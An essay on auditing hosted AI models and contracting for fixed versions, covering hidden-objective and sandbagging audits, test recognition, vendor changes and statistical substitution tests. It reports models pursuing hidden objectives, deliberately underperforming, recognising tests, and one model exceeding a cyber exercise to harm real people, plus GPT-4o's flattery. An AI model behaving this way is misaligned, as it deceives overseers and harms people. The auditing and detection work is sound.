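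In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such access helps. They gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, the automatic grader used in training. The training had taught it about supposed flaws in such graders, including giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. Four teams then searched the model for worrying behaviour without knowing its objective.

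The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. Their methods included studying internal features, provoking the model into revealing answers and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the model requests and did not find it. This is useful evidence that deeper access helps, but it comes from one model and four teams. The training data that the successful teams could search included documents that discussed the flaws the model had learned to exploit. A vendor that wanted to hide an objective could withhold such documents.

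In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and another group tried to identify the underperforming ones. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internals were more promising but still not reliable. Training on one correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming deliberately, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been.

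Developers also have limited confidence in their tools for reading a model's internal activity. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that the company now runs production monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but his team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An outside auditor with a few weeks and less experience of the model should be at least as cautious. The auditor can directly test any trigger the tools point to, but a trigger may still exist even if the tools reveal nothing.

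### Training records and staff

An auditor can use training records to answer some questions that are very hard to settle from the model alone. If someone trained the model to treat a certain phrase differently, the training data may contain hundreds of examples of the phrase, and an auditor could find them with a text search. Logs may record when a filter changed and who approved it. Interviews help the auditor check whether staff follow the written procedure, particularly if people in different teams describe the same decision.

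Preparing records for an outsider can expose mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. In August, Anthropic's staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, when they found a set that the search had missed. This set contained a fourth incident (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

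Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. An audit team could not read that many transcripts, so it would have to rely on automated searches and read a sample by hand, including some the searches had not flagged.

Auditors also cannot see from a company's records what the company left out of them. Brundage and colleagues propose checking for missing training runs through compute accounting, which means comparing the computing power a company used with the work it declared. If a large block of machines was busy for a month with no recorded purpose, the auditor would know to ask about it. A small amount of extra training might not leave a noticeable gap.

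### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same way in a test as in normal service, but Anthropic's measurements give reason to doubt this. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes automated audits in which investigators also examined the model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked a choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema (2026) objects in a LessWrong forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, this changed the model's behaviour.

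A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, which would make the audit too favourable. It could also behave worse if it treats the consequences as unreal. Something like this happened when AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately switched on. The model was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests.

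Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later recreated the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

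The benefits agency could make its tests harder to recognise by having its auditor mix old files into the daily stream of real claims, in the same format and through the same account, and remove the results before they reach a caseworker. This also makes it harder for the vendor to give the auditor special treatment. The method works less well for rare failures, since a file written to provoke one may look like a test wherever it appears.

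### How much assurance to buy

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor can verify without taking the company's word. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Typical access | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers and token probabilities from several versions; some safeguards off; selected documents | Intentional concealment; abilities that take skill to bring out |
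| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal access; samples of training logs; decision records; staff across several teams | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment; secret training |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Tampered monitoring; collusion; compromised hardware |
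| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought the two higher levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

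The right level depends on what the state is worried about. AAL-1 or AAL-2 may be enough to catch careless testing or a badly chosen filter. But even AAL-2 assumes that the vendor is not actively deceiving its auditors, so a state worried that the vendor has planted a hidden trigger, perhaps under pressure from its home government, would need AAL-3 or AAL-4. Until those levels become practical, the state should not use the model for tasks where such a trigger would do unacceptable harm.

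Cost is another obstacle. The agency spends $12,500 a year on the model, and the cheapest audit would cost at least 24 times as much. If a hundred public bodies shared a $600,000 audit of the common model, each would pay $6,000 but would still have to test its own instructions and files. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to make audits a condition of public procurement, which would give vendors a reason to arrange audits that many customers could use.

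### Secrecy, security and the choice of auditor

Vendors have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the vendor's safeguards, and an auditor's laptop may be easier to break into than a data centre. Hurel and colleagues list other risks, including tampering with the model, accidental leaks and passwords that still work after the audit ends. These risks are real for any developer, although Google supported the project and the taskforce behind it included people from AI companies.

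These risks are a better reason to impose controls on the auditor than to refuse access. In company mergers, specialists examine a rival's confidential records in a clean room, an isolated space or computer system, and keep the details from colleagues who could exploit them. A model auditor could likewise work at the vendor's site on monitored machines, with read-only access that expires on a fixed date, and the weights would stay there. The auditor could report to the agency that "the training data contained no special instructions about this employer" without giving it a copy or revealing the rest.

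The auditor also needs to keep its tests secret, since a vendor that sees them can prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the vendor cannot observe or influence. They cite trials by OpenMined, which develops privacy software, with Anthropic and AISI. These used secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip designed to keep data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. So far the trials have covered only small systems that are not in commercial use. The agency also needs separate proof that the copy in the clean room is the one answering its requests.

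Both sides have to accept the auditor. If the vendor pays, the auditor may soften its findings to win the next contract, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require waiting periods when people move between the audit firm and that company. They also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but there are so few leading AI developers that a specialist firm might struggle to stay below that.

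If the agency paid the auditor, the financial pressure would be gone, but the auditor would still need the vendor's permission to return. The order form could list firms acceptable to both sides, let the agency choose among them, and forbid the vendor to remove a firm because of its findings.

Nationality is harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of a developer's information, so the agency's own engineers might not be allowed into the clean room. An auditor from the vendor's country could enter but would answer to the same government as the vendor. A mixed team could help, with the buyer state's members choosing the tests and cleared members handling the restricted material. The buyer state would still have to trust the cleared members about anything its own people could not see.

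## Pinned versions: what stays fixed and what still changes

A pinned version preserves part of the configuration that an audit examined. It normally fixes the weights for one to two years, but the serving stack can still change.

### Fixed names and moving names

Every request the agency sends includes a model name. If the name is `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, OpenAI uses the GPT-4.1 snapshot dated 14 April 2025. The name can also be an alias, which the vendor can redirect to a newer snapshot.

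A model's name does not always show whether it refers to a fixed version or one that can change. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. Google's `gemini-flash-latest` is openly an alias that changes. Google switched it to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

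Even when a user requests a specific model by name, the provider can send the request to a different one. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, lists a similar plan for Gemini 4 Argon. Google released that model in October and announced on 1 December that requests for it would go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

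Google announces these switches, which spare customers an outage. But an agency that missed the notice would keep receiving answers, now from a model it had never tested. Failed requests would at least alert its staff to the change.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT under the same name, and the model began to flatter users and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI's measurements and a trial with some users had looked good, although a few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company first edited the hidden instructions to limit the damage, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. Developers could stay on the older version by naming a dated snapshot instead of `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the alias meant to follow ChatGPT, but ChatGPT users did not have that choice.

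Researchers had been arguing about such changes since 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They added non-prime numbers and found that each snapshot usually gave one answer regardless of the number, and that this answer had changed between snapshots. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then ran a balanced test, in which accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%.

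Both snapshots are no longer available, but the benefits agency could make the same mistake. If it tested a new version only on urgent files, a model that called every file urgent would get a perfect score.

### How long a version lasts

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a public model retires. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was available for 14 months on Anthropic's own service. It will stay available on Amazon's Bedrock until April 2027, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, although Anthropic may charge more for it from January. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets different rules for models launched since 7 September 2026. Most get six months' notice, but some get only 45 days, so the agency should check a model's page before building on that model.

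| Service | Minimum notice | Life of one version | Requests after retirement | Longer support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; less for safety or compliance | GPT-5: to 11 December 2026, 16 months | Fail | Dedicated capacity in some cases |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: to 30 November 2026, 14 months | Fail | Keeps retired weights, without customer access |
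| Google, Gemini API | Varies; two weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.7 Flash: to 8 October 2026, 8 weeks | Go to a newer model in recent cases | None announced |
| Google Cloud, enterprise platform | Varies; end date follows release of a successor | Gemini 2.0 Flash: to 1 June 2026, 16 months | Fail | Extended access for one model, according to a customer |
| Microsoft | 60 days; end date set at launch | GPT-4.1: to 14 October 2026, 18 months | Go to a newer model on standard deployments, unless the customer opts out | No extensions |
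| AWS, models launched before 7 September 2026 | 6 months | Claude Sonnet 4.5: to 8 April 2027, 18 months | Fail | Private arrangement with the developer |
| AWS, later models | 6 months or 45 days | Earliest end date on the model's page, where one applies | Fail | Private arrangement with the developer |

Vendors do not always keep to these minimums. In October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half the six months it promises for generally available models, and did not include a reason in the notice. AWS retired Claude 3 Haiku in Mumbai and Singapore about five weeks after marking it for retirement there, although it promises six months. An agency that needs a particular end date should have it written into the order form.

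The same version can also last longer with one seller than another. In June 2026 Microsoft planned to retire GPT-4.1 three months before the date OpenAI later set for its own service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported in mid-November, more than a month after Google's other service began redirecting requests for it.

An old version may become unavailable before its end date if nobody uses it. Once AWS has announced a model's retirement, customers may lose access if they don't use it for 15 days. If the agency keeps its previous version as a fallback, it should send that version a few files every week.

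A replacement may not be available where the buyer needs it. A developer whose data had to stay in Canada asked on Google's customer forum what to use when Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its October 2026 deadline (*Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*). The newer models seemed to run only in the United States, in the European Union or across Google's global network. The developer had received a notice of "Extended Lifecycle Access" but did not know whether it would apply in Canada. On 9 November Google Cloud added Gemini 3.8 Flash there.

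US agencies face a similar problem. Customers of Microsoft's ordinary cloud can usually try a replacement about 90 days before Microsoft retires the old model, but customers of its separate cloud for US government bodies get about 30 days, according to Microsoft. Agencies can test earlier in the ordinary cloud, but perhaps not with real case files.

Anthropic is unusual in committing to preserve the weights of retired models, and it hopes to make past models available again at some point. Its minimum commitment lasts only as long as the company exists, so it might not help in a bankruptcy, and it doesn't give customers a right to use the preserved copy. Such a right could be useful in an appeal. If a family challenged a delay two years later, the agency could rerun their file on the old model and see whether changing one detail moved it to another queue.

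### What changes around fixed weights

In September 2025 Anthropic told customers that snapshots with the same date were identical on every platform and "do not change". That month it also published its account of the three faults that had spoiled some of Claude's answers without any change to the weights. Anthropic's current documentation acknowledges that routing, safety filters and sampling can change, and says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts behaving differently. Anthropic also promises not to update a model's "configuration", but does not define the word, so customers cannot tell which settings are protected.

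The routing fault began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. It grew much worse after 29 August, when Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, without intending to change how Claude answered.

Hardware and numerical precision together caused the compiler bug. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip. On Google's chips, some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the program could identify different next words as the most probable. In late August Anthropic updated the software to improve precision and removed an old workaround, which exposed the bug. A customer could therefore get a worse answer depending on which chip handled the request.

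Hidden instructions are easy to change because they are ordinary text. On 14 May 2025 someone edited the instructions for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. In July Grok posted antisemitic messages after xAI changed the software around the model. That change was live for 16 hours, and xAI said it was independent of the underlying language model. The benefits agency writes most of its own instructions, so it is less exposed to such changes than Grok's users were.

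Filters can differ between customers as well as over time. On 14 September 2026 Google Cloud began offering Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some default restrictions on four Claude models for approved security organisations. Two customers can therefore request the same snapshot and get different refusals. This is sensible for security work, but another customer's test results may not apply to the benefits agency.

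The tools that prepare a request can also change what the model receives. According to Releasebot, Google's service began converting old Word files into page images on 5 November 2026. The model might now be able to read, for example, a photograph of an eviction notice pasted into a claimant's letter. The agency would probably welcome this, but the change could also move files between queues while the model's name stayed the same.

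Vendors sometimes remove settings that customers used to make answers more consistent. One is temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less probable next word. The version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects requests that set it, and Anthropic advises customers to guide the model through their instructions instead. An agency that relied on a low temperature would need to pin the API version as well as the model, but even older API versions reject custom temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models.

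### Repairing a pinned model

A pinned model also keeps its flaws. Suppose people start sharing a sentence online that makes the model put any claim in the urgent queue. Retraining could remove the weakness, but the new weights would be a new version. The vendor can add a filter or a hidden instruction much faster, perhaps within hours, and still keep its promise not to change the weights. Vendors therefore have a good reason to resist pinning the whole serving stack.

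Some people think a flawed version should not stay available at all. When users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, VentureBeat reported the counterargument that the model was especially prone to flattering users and reinforcing delusions, and that users' attachment to it was part of the problem. This argument is weaker for a model that only sorts files, but a vendor that keeps one version for everyone has to consider its most vulnerable users as well as the benefits agency.

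Parallel running works best when a new version replaces an old one. The agency sends each file to both versions for a month but uses only the old version's answers. At 1,000 files a day and five cents a file, the extra requests would cost about $1,050 over 21 working days. If the two versions give different answers on 3% of files, caseworkers have 30 files a day to examine, which takes seven and a half hours at fifteen minutes each. The agency can then see whether the new version's decisions are better or only different. This does not work for a change to a filter unless the vendor keeps the old filter running too, and a month is too long to delay an urgent repair.

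The contract could require notice of planned changes to the serving stack and give the agency a right to retest. The vendor might give the agency ten working days to try the new configuration on a separate test connection. If too many files moved to a different queue, the agency could refuse the change for a fixed period or leave on the same terms as after a failed audit. The main difficulty is deciding which changes count, since a vendor may adjust its routing every day and will not ask every customer first. The parties could exempt routine adjustments that keep the agency's results within an agreed margin, but the agency would need to be able to detect a breach from outside.

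An emergency exception lets the vendor change the model first and explain afterwards. It should cover flaws that could cause serious harm before the notice period ends, and the vendor should have to tell the agency within a day which part it changed and when. The vendor could withhold technical details that might help attackers until the repair is complete, but it would have no similar reason to hide that it had made a change. The agency could then have caseworkers check 40 random files a day by hand until it had retested the model.

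The vendor will have to decide what counts as an emergency, because there may be no time to argue. To discourage the vendor from calling every change urgent, the contract could give the agency the same right to leave if the agency retests the model within thirty days and the model fails. The vendor could also have the same duty to disclose when it tightens its safeguards under an order from its government, unless the order forbids disclosure.

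These three methods suit different situations, so the agency should ask for all of them. If it can get only one, I would choose disclosure of every material change, because without it the agency will not know when to use the others.

### A clause covering the whole configuration

A clause for the benefits agency could read as follows, with the technical details in an annex that both sides sign:

1. The vendor will answer the agency's requests only with the named snapshot. If that snapshot is unavailable, the request will fail and will not go to another model.
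2. The vendor will show the agency or its auditor any instructions it adds to requests, and will keep their wording fixed.
3. The annex will list every filter that can block or alter a request or answer, with its version and settings. When a filter blocks a file, the response will identify the filter.
4. The annex will list the groups of servers that may handle the agency's files, the types of chip they use and the numerical precision at which they run the model.
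5. The vendor will keep the API version, the sampling settings and the limits on the length of files and answers fixed.
6. The vendor will keep the software that reads attached documents fixed, and will not give the model any other tool without the agency's consent.
7. The vendor will give notice of any change to these items and let the agency retest, except in an emergency as defined in the contract. It will record every change, including emergency ones, in a log that the agency can read.
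8. The vendor will support the snapshot until a stated date. For three years after that, it will rerun individual files on the retired model when the agency needs them for an appeal.

Even if the vendor kept every promise, the agency would not get identical answers every time. Sampling involves chance, and rounding can vary slightly with what else a server is processing. The agency could run 2,000 reference files several times before launch to measure the normal variation. If about 0.5% of them changed queue between runs, the contract might treat a shift of more than 1.5% as a reason to investigate.

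A vendor is unlikely to maintain a separate serving stack for one small customer, but might for a large group of public bodies that accepted the same configuration. A small agency buying alone could focus on items 1, 3 and 7, which mostly require the vendor to stop silent redirects and report what it changes.

The clause also has to cover replacements, because public contracts often outlast models. EU rules normally limit framework agreements, under which public bodies place repeated orders, to four years. Suppose the agency tests a newly launched model while comparing bids, and the service begins nine months later. If the model lasts 14 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on Anthropic's service, the agency can use it for only five. Over a four-year contract it would have to change models four times, even if each replacement was launched on the day of the switch. With Microsoft's 18-month lifetime,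 it would have to change three times.

Each replacement needs a new annex and a new test, and 60 days' notice leaves little time to deal with a failed test. The agency could ask for at least six months' notice, with both versions available for the last three months. If no replacement passed its tests, the vendor would have to keep the old version running for another six months while the agency looked for a different supplier.

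## Testing from outside whether the model has changed

A vendor that has agreed to keep a whole configuration fixed may still change it, deliberately or by mistake, without telling the agency. To check, the agency can send test requests and compare the answers with those the promised model would give. Answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the agency needs a statistical test.

### Two distributions of answers

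Let *x* be a request, such as a case file with the agency's instructions, and *y* an answer. The promised model gives that answer with probability *P*(*y*|*x*), and the service gives it with probability *Q*(*y*|*x*). For one file, *P* might be 70% for "urgent" and 30% for "routine", while *Q* is 50% for each. The agency cannot see either distribution, so it can only collect answers and judge whether they are consistent with *P* and *Q* being equal for every request.

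A test can raise a false alarm, reporting a change when there is none, or it can miss a real change. The agency chooses the false-alarm rate it will accept, called the significance level and often set at 5%. A test's power is its chance of detecting a particular change. The same test can have 99% power against a swap to a much smaller model and almost none against a slight loss of numerical precision.

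Partial substitution is harder to detect. If the provider sends a share *q* of requests to a substitute with answer distribution *S*, the agency receives a mixture:

*Q*(*y*|*x*) = (1 − *q*) × *P*(*y*|*x*) + *q* × *S*(*y*|*x*)

As *q* shrinks, *Q* moves closer to *P*, and the agency needs more answers to tell them apart.

Like a black-box audit, the test will not detect a hidden trigger that never appears in the samples. A difference may also be an improvement, since repairing a flaw changes *Q* too.

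### Repeating a fixed set of files

The simplest method is a fixed task battery. At launch, the agency has the model sort a set of files whose correct queues are already known, and stores the answers. Later it runs the same files again and compares the error rates. It should also count the files that moved to another queue, because a new model can make the same number of mistakes but in different claimants' files.

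Suppose the model wrongly refuses 2% of files at launch and the agency wants to notice a rise to 5%. For two independent samples, the number of requests needed in each is approximately

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.02 and *p*₂ is 0.05. The constant *a* is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, counting changes in either direction, and *b* is 0.84 for 80% power, which means the agency would miss one such rise in five. The result is 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585 requests before the change and 585 after it. At five cents a file, each sample costs about $29.

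If the change affects a tenth of the traffic, the overall refusal rate rises from 2% to only 2.3%. The difference is ten times smaller, and the formula divides by the square of the difference, so each sample must now contain about 36,700 requests. That costs $1,835, or takes more than seven weeks if the agency uses real claims. Anthropic's routing error affected about 0.8% of requests in its first weeks. If a fault that small raised refusals from 2% to 5% on the affected requests, the agency would need 5.4 million files in each sample, more than it receives in twenty years.

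Sending the same files both times makes a change easier to detect, because differences between files no longer affect the comparison. If the change only adds refusals, and the model otherwise treats each file consistently, about 260 files sent twice are enough to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 5%.

An agency that tests every week at the 5% level will get an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, even if the model never changes. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. To keep that chance at or below 5%, the agency can divide the significance level by 52. It then needs about 1,280 requests in each sample instead of 585, and weekly testing costs about $3,300 a year, a quarter of what the agency spends on the model.

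A cheaper approach is to repeat the test on separate samples after each alarm and contact the vendor only if the second test also raises an alarm. Two false alarms in a row would occur about once in eight years. However, this approach has less power to detect changes, because a real rise to 5% would have only a 64% chance of triggering both alarms in a given week.

### Comparing answers without marking them

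A two-sample test compares two sets of answers directly, so nobody has to decide which answers are correct. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents one based on a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two texts are. This kernel counts the positions at which two answers match.

The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to a trusted copy and to the service, collecting about ten answers per prompt from each. The auditor then calculates three averages: the similarity of two answers from the trusted copy, of two answers from the service, and of one answer from each. The kernel distance is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third. Suppose answers from the same source match at 30 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at 22. The distance is then 30 + 30 − 44 = 16. If the two sources were the same model, the distance would be close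 to zero.

To test whether a distance of 16 could arise by chance, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a distance of 16 or more, the auditor reports a difference.

In simulations with open-weight models, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect reduced precision and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. When the auditor could compare only characters, as with most commercial services, the test still detected every swap between unrelated models and about three-quarters of the swaps within Meta's Llama family.

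This test flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services in 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One service, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B, differed from Meta's published weights about as much as that model differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimisations that could change the answers. One of them, Together AI, passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and the researchers told no provider about the work before publishing it.

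A string comparison can also pick up trivial differences. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the kernel test to a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, and it found a difference every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test found a difference 21% of the time.

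Zhu and colleagues' own method needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt on a trusted local copy and uses that copy to score how predictable the words are in each of the 101 answers. The auditor then ranks the service's answer among the local ones by score. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts spread evenly from lowest to highest, and if the ranks bunch together, the models differ. Zhu and colleagues used 100 ordinary user prompts per test.

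The test's power, averaged over every possible share of substituted traffic, was 86% to 90% against hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safeguards and 39% to 64% against copies compressed to 4-bit numbers. Its power against 8-bit copies was 13% or less, and the kernel test did little better. A provider could probably save money by using 8-bit weights without either test detecting the switch, although a change that small may also matter little for sorting claims.

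### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return token probabilities to ordinary customers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. Because these probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, they average several readings for each candidate token, compare the averages from two periods, and use random shuffling to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

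The sensitivity test used 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models. The token-probability method could detect a single step of further training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 overall, compared with 0.878 for a battery of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the kernel test. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with token probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the kernel test. An earlier monitoring project, which ran a set of benchmark tasks on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

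Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models. They asked four of the companies about earlier cases. Two did not reply, and the other two declined to give details, although one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

The researchers suspected no change in any of the 19 OpenAI services in the sample, which is some evidence that the company keeps its versions stable. However, they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they could have missed smaller changes.

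The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned. A provider can also withdraw or restrict this feature. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, though not on its own service. The method also cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software. The agency can therefore use it as a cheap first check to decide when to run the more expensive test on real files.

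### Questions that identify a model

Models differ in which obscure facts they get wrong, and they often repeat the same wrong answer. One model may always put the length of a minor river at 214 kilometres, while others give different figures. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use such answers as a fingerprint:

1. The auditor asks the official service to propose numerical facts on many subjects and turns them into short questions.
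2. The auditor asks each question several times under different settings and keeps those that always get the same answer, right or wrong.
3. The auditor asks the official service again and measures how often it departs from its own record.
4. The auditor puts the same questions to the suspect service and reports a difference if it departs from the record significantly more often.

For GPT-5.4, this left 317 questions, and the official service differed from its record on about five of them (1.6%). Allowing for sampling error, a suspect service would have to differ on about 20 to trigger an alarm.

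In tests on 16 commercial models, the method detected all 155 substitutions of a cheaper model or one in the same price class, and raised no false alarms in 16 tests comparing a model with itself. With only 16 such tests, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 17%. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

Partial substitution remained difficult to detect. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the method reached 95% power only when the provider replaced 15% to 34% of requests with a budget model, depending on the pair. For substitutes of the same class, the share had to be 22% to 55%. A provider that sent a tenth of the agency's files to a weaker model would probably escape detection. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* similarly uses patterns in the text models produce when asked for random text.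 It estimates how many requests an audit needs, and can estimate the substituted share if the auditor already has a fingerprint of the substitute.

Fang and colleagues also audited resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes resellers' indirect services as an unregulated shadow market. The test flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms, and most of the flagged services claimed to offer Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This pattern is consistent with resellers substituting models to save money, but Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would require independent evidence.

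Before using identifying questions, the agency should get the vendor's written permission, since standard terms may treat them as reverse engineering.

### When an honest change looks like a substitution

All these tests compare a service with one reference configuration, so if the contract lets the vendor adjust its settings, a permitted adjustment can look like a different model. Fang and colleagues tested five genuine models with ordinary role instructions, retrieved documents and different temperatures. The kernel test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials, three other methods did so in 6 to 23, and their own method did so in none.

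That robustness did not hold under a different set of changes. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested services for coding agents, programs that use a model to read, edit and run code. The tests used the genuine open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, served in nine configurations that a provider might legitimately use. The fingerprint questions gave a false alarm in 67.5% of audits under one recommended setting for reasoning before answering. With reasoning switched off, the kernel test, the rank test and the random-text method gave a false alarm in every audit. Each research team found that its own method did best under the conditions it chose, so a buyer should try a method on its own service before relying on it.

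Collecting more data makes this problem worse. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the average false alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as an audit grew from one batch of tasks to four. A larger sample makes the test more likely to detect real changes in behaviour, including those the contract allows, which count as false alarms.

When the margin for error was wide enough to accept every permitted configuration of the coding agent, the test detected only 26.3% of substitutions across the audits. Some substitutes, including a 4-bit copy of the model, behaved more like the default configuration than permitted variants did, so a margin that accepted those variants also accepted the substitutes.

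CertClaim instead starts from a list of permitted configurations. The auditor records the genuine model in each one, then compares the service with every recording, using both the agent's behaviour on coding tasks and answers to separate test questions. The auditor reports a substitution only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. If different configurations were allowed to explain different parts of the evidence, a compressed copy could pass by resembling one configuration on the coding tasks and another on the questions.

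Lu and colleagues tried this on eight models, using 44 models in all and about 37,000 coding-agent runs. The method detected an average of 97% of substitutions at a 1% false-alarm rate. When the provider substituted another model for a quarter of the traffic, the method detected 71% to 100% of cases using one batch of tasks, depending on the model. It was weakest against blends of the promised model with a closely related one, some of which changed behaviour less than the permitted settings did.

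The benefits agency could apply the same idea through its contract. If the annex allows only one configuration, one set of reference answers is enough. If the vendor wants to switch between two levels of numerical precision, the annex should list both, and the vendor should let the agency record reference answers under each.

The agency must also decide whether it wants to detect a different model or worse service. A margin that lets a 4-bit copy pass is too wide if the contract promises particular weights. The same margin may be acceptable if the agency only needs urgent files to reach the urgent queue, which it can measure directly with a test on its own files.

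### Marking the model's summaries

If the vendor cooperates, an auditor can build an identifying mark into the service. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the short summary of reasoning that some services show beside an answer. For each model, the auditor secretly selects about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those words in its summaries. The vendor runs the add-on without learning which words were selected.

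To check a summary, the auditor counts how many of its words are on the list. In an unmarked summary of 100 words, about 30 would be on the list by chance. If the right model with its add-on normally uses 45 listed words, a summary with only 31 suggests that something else wrote it.

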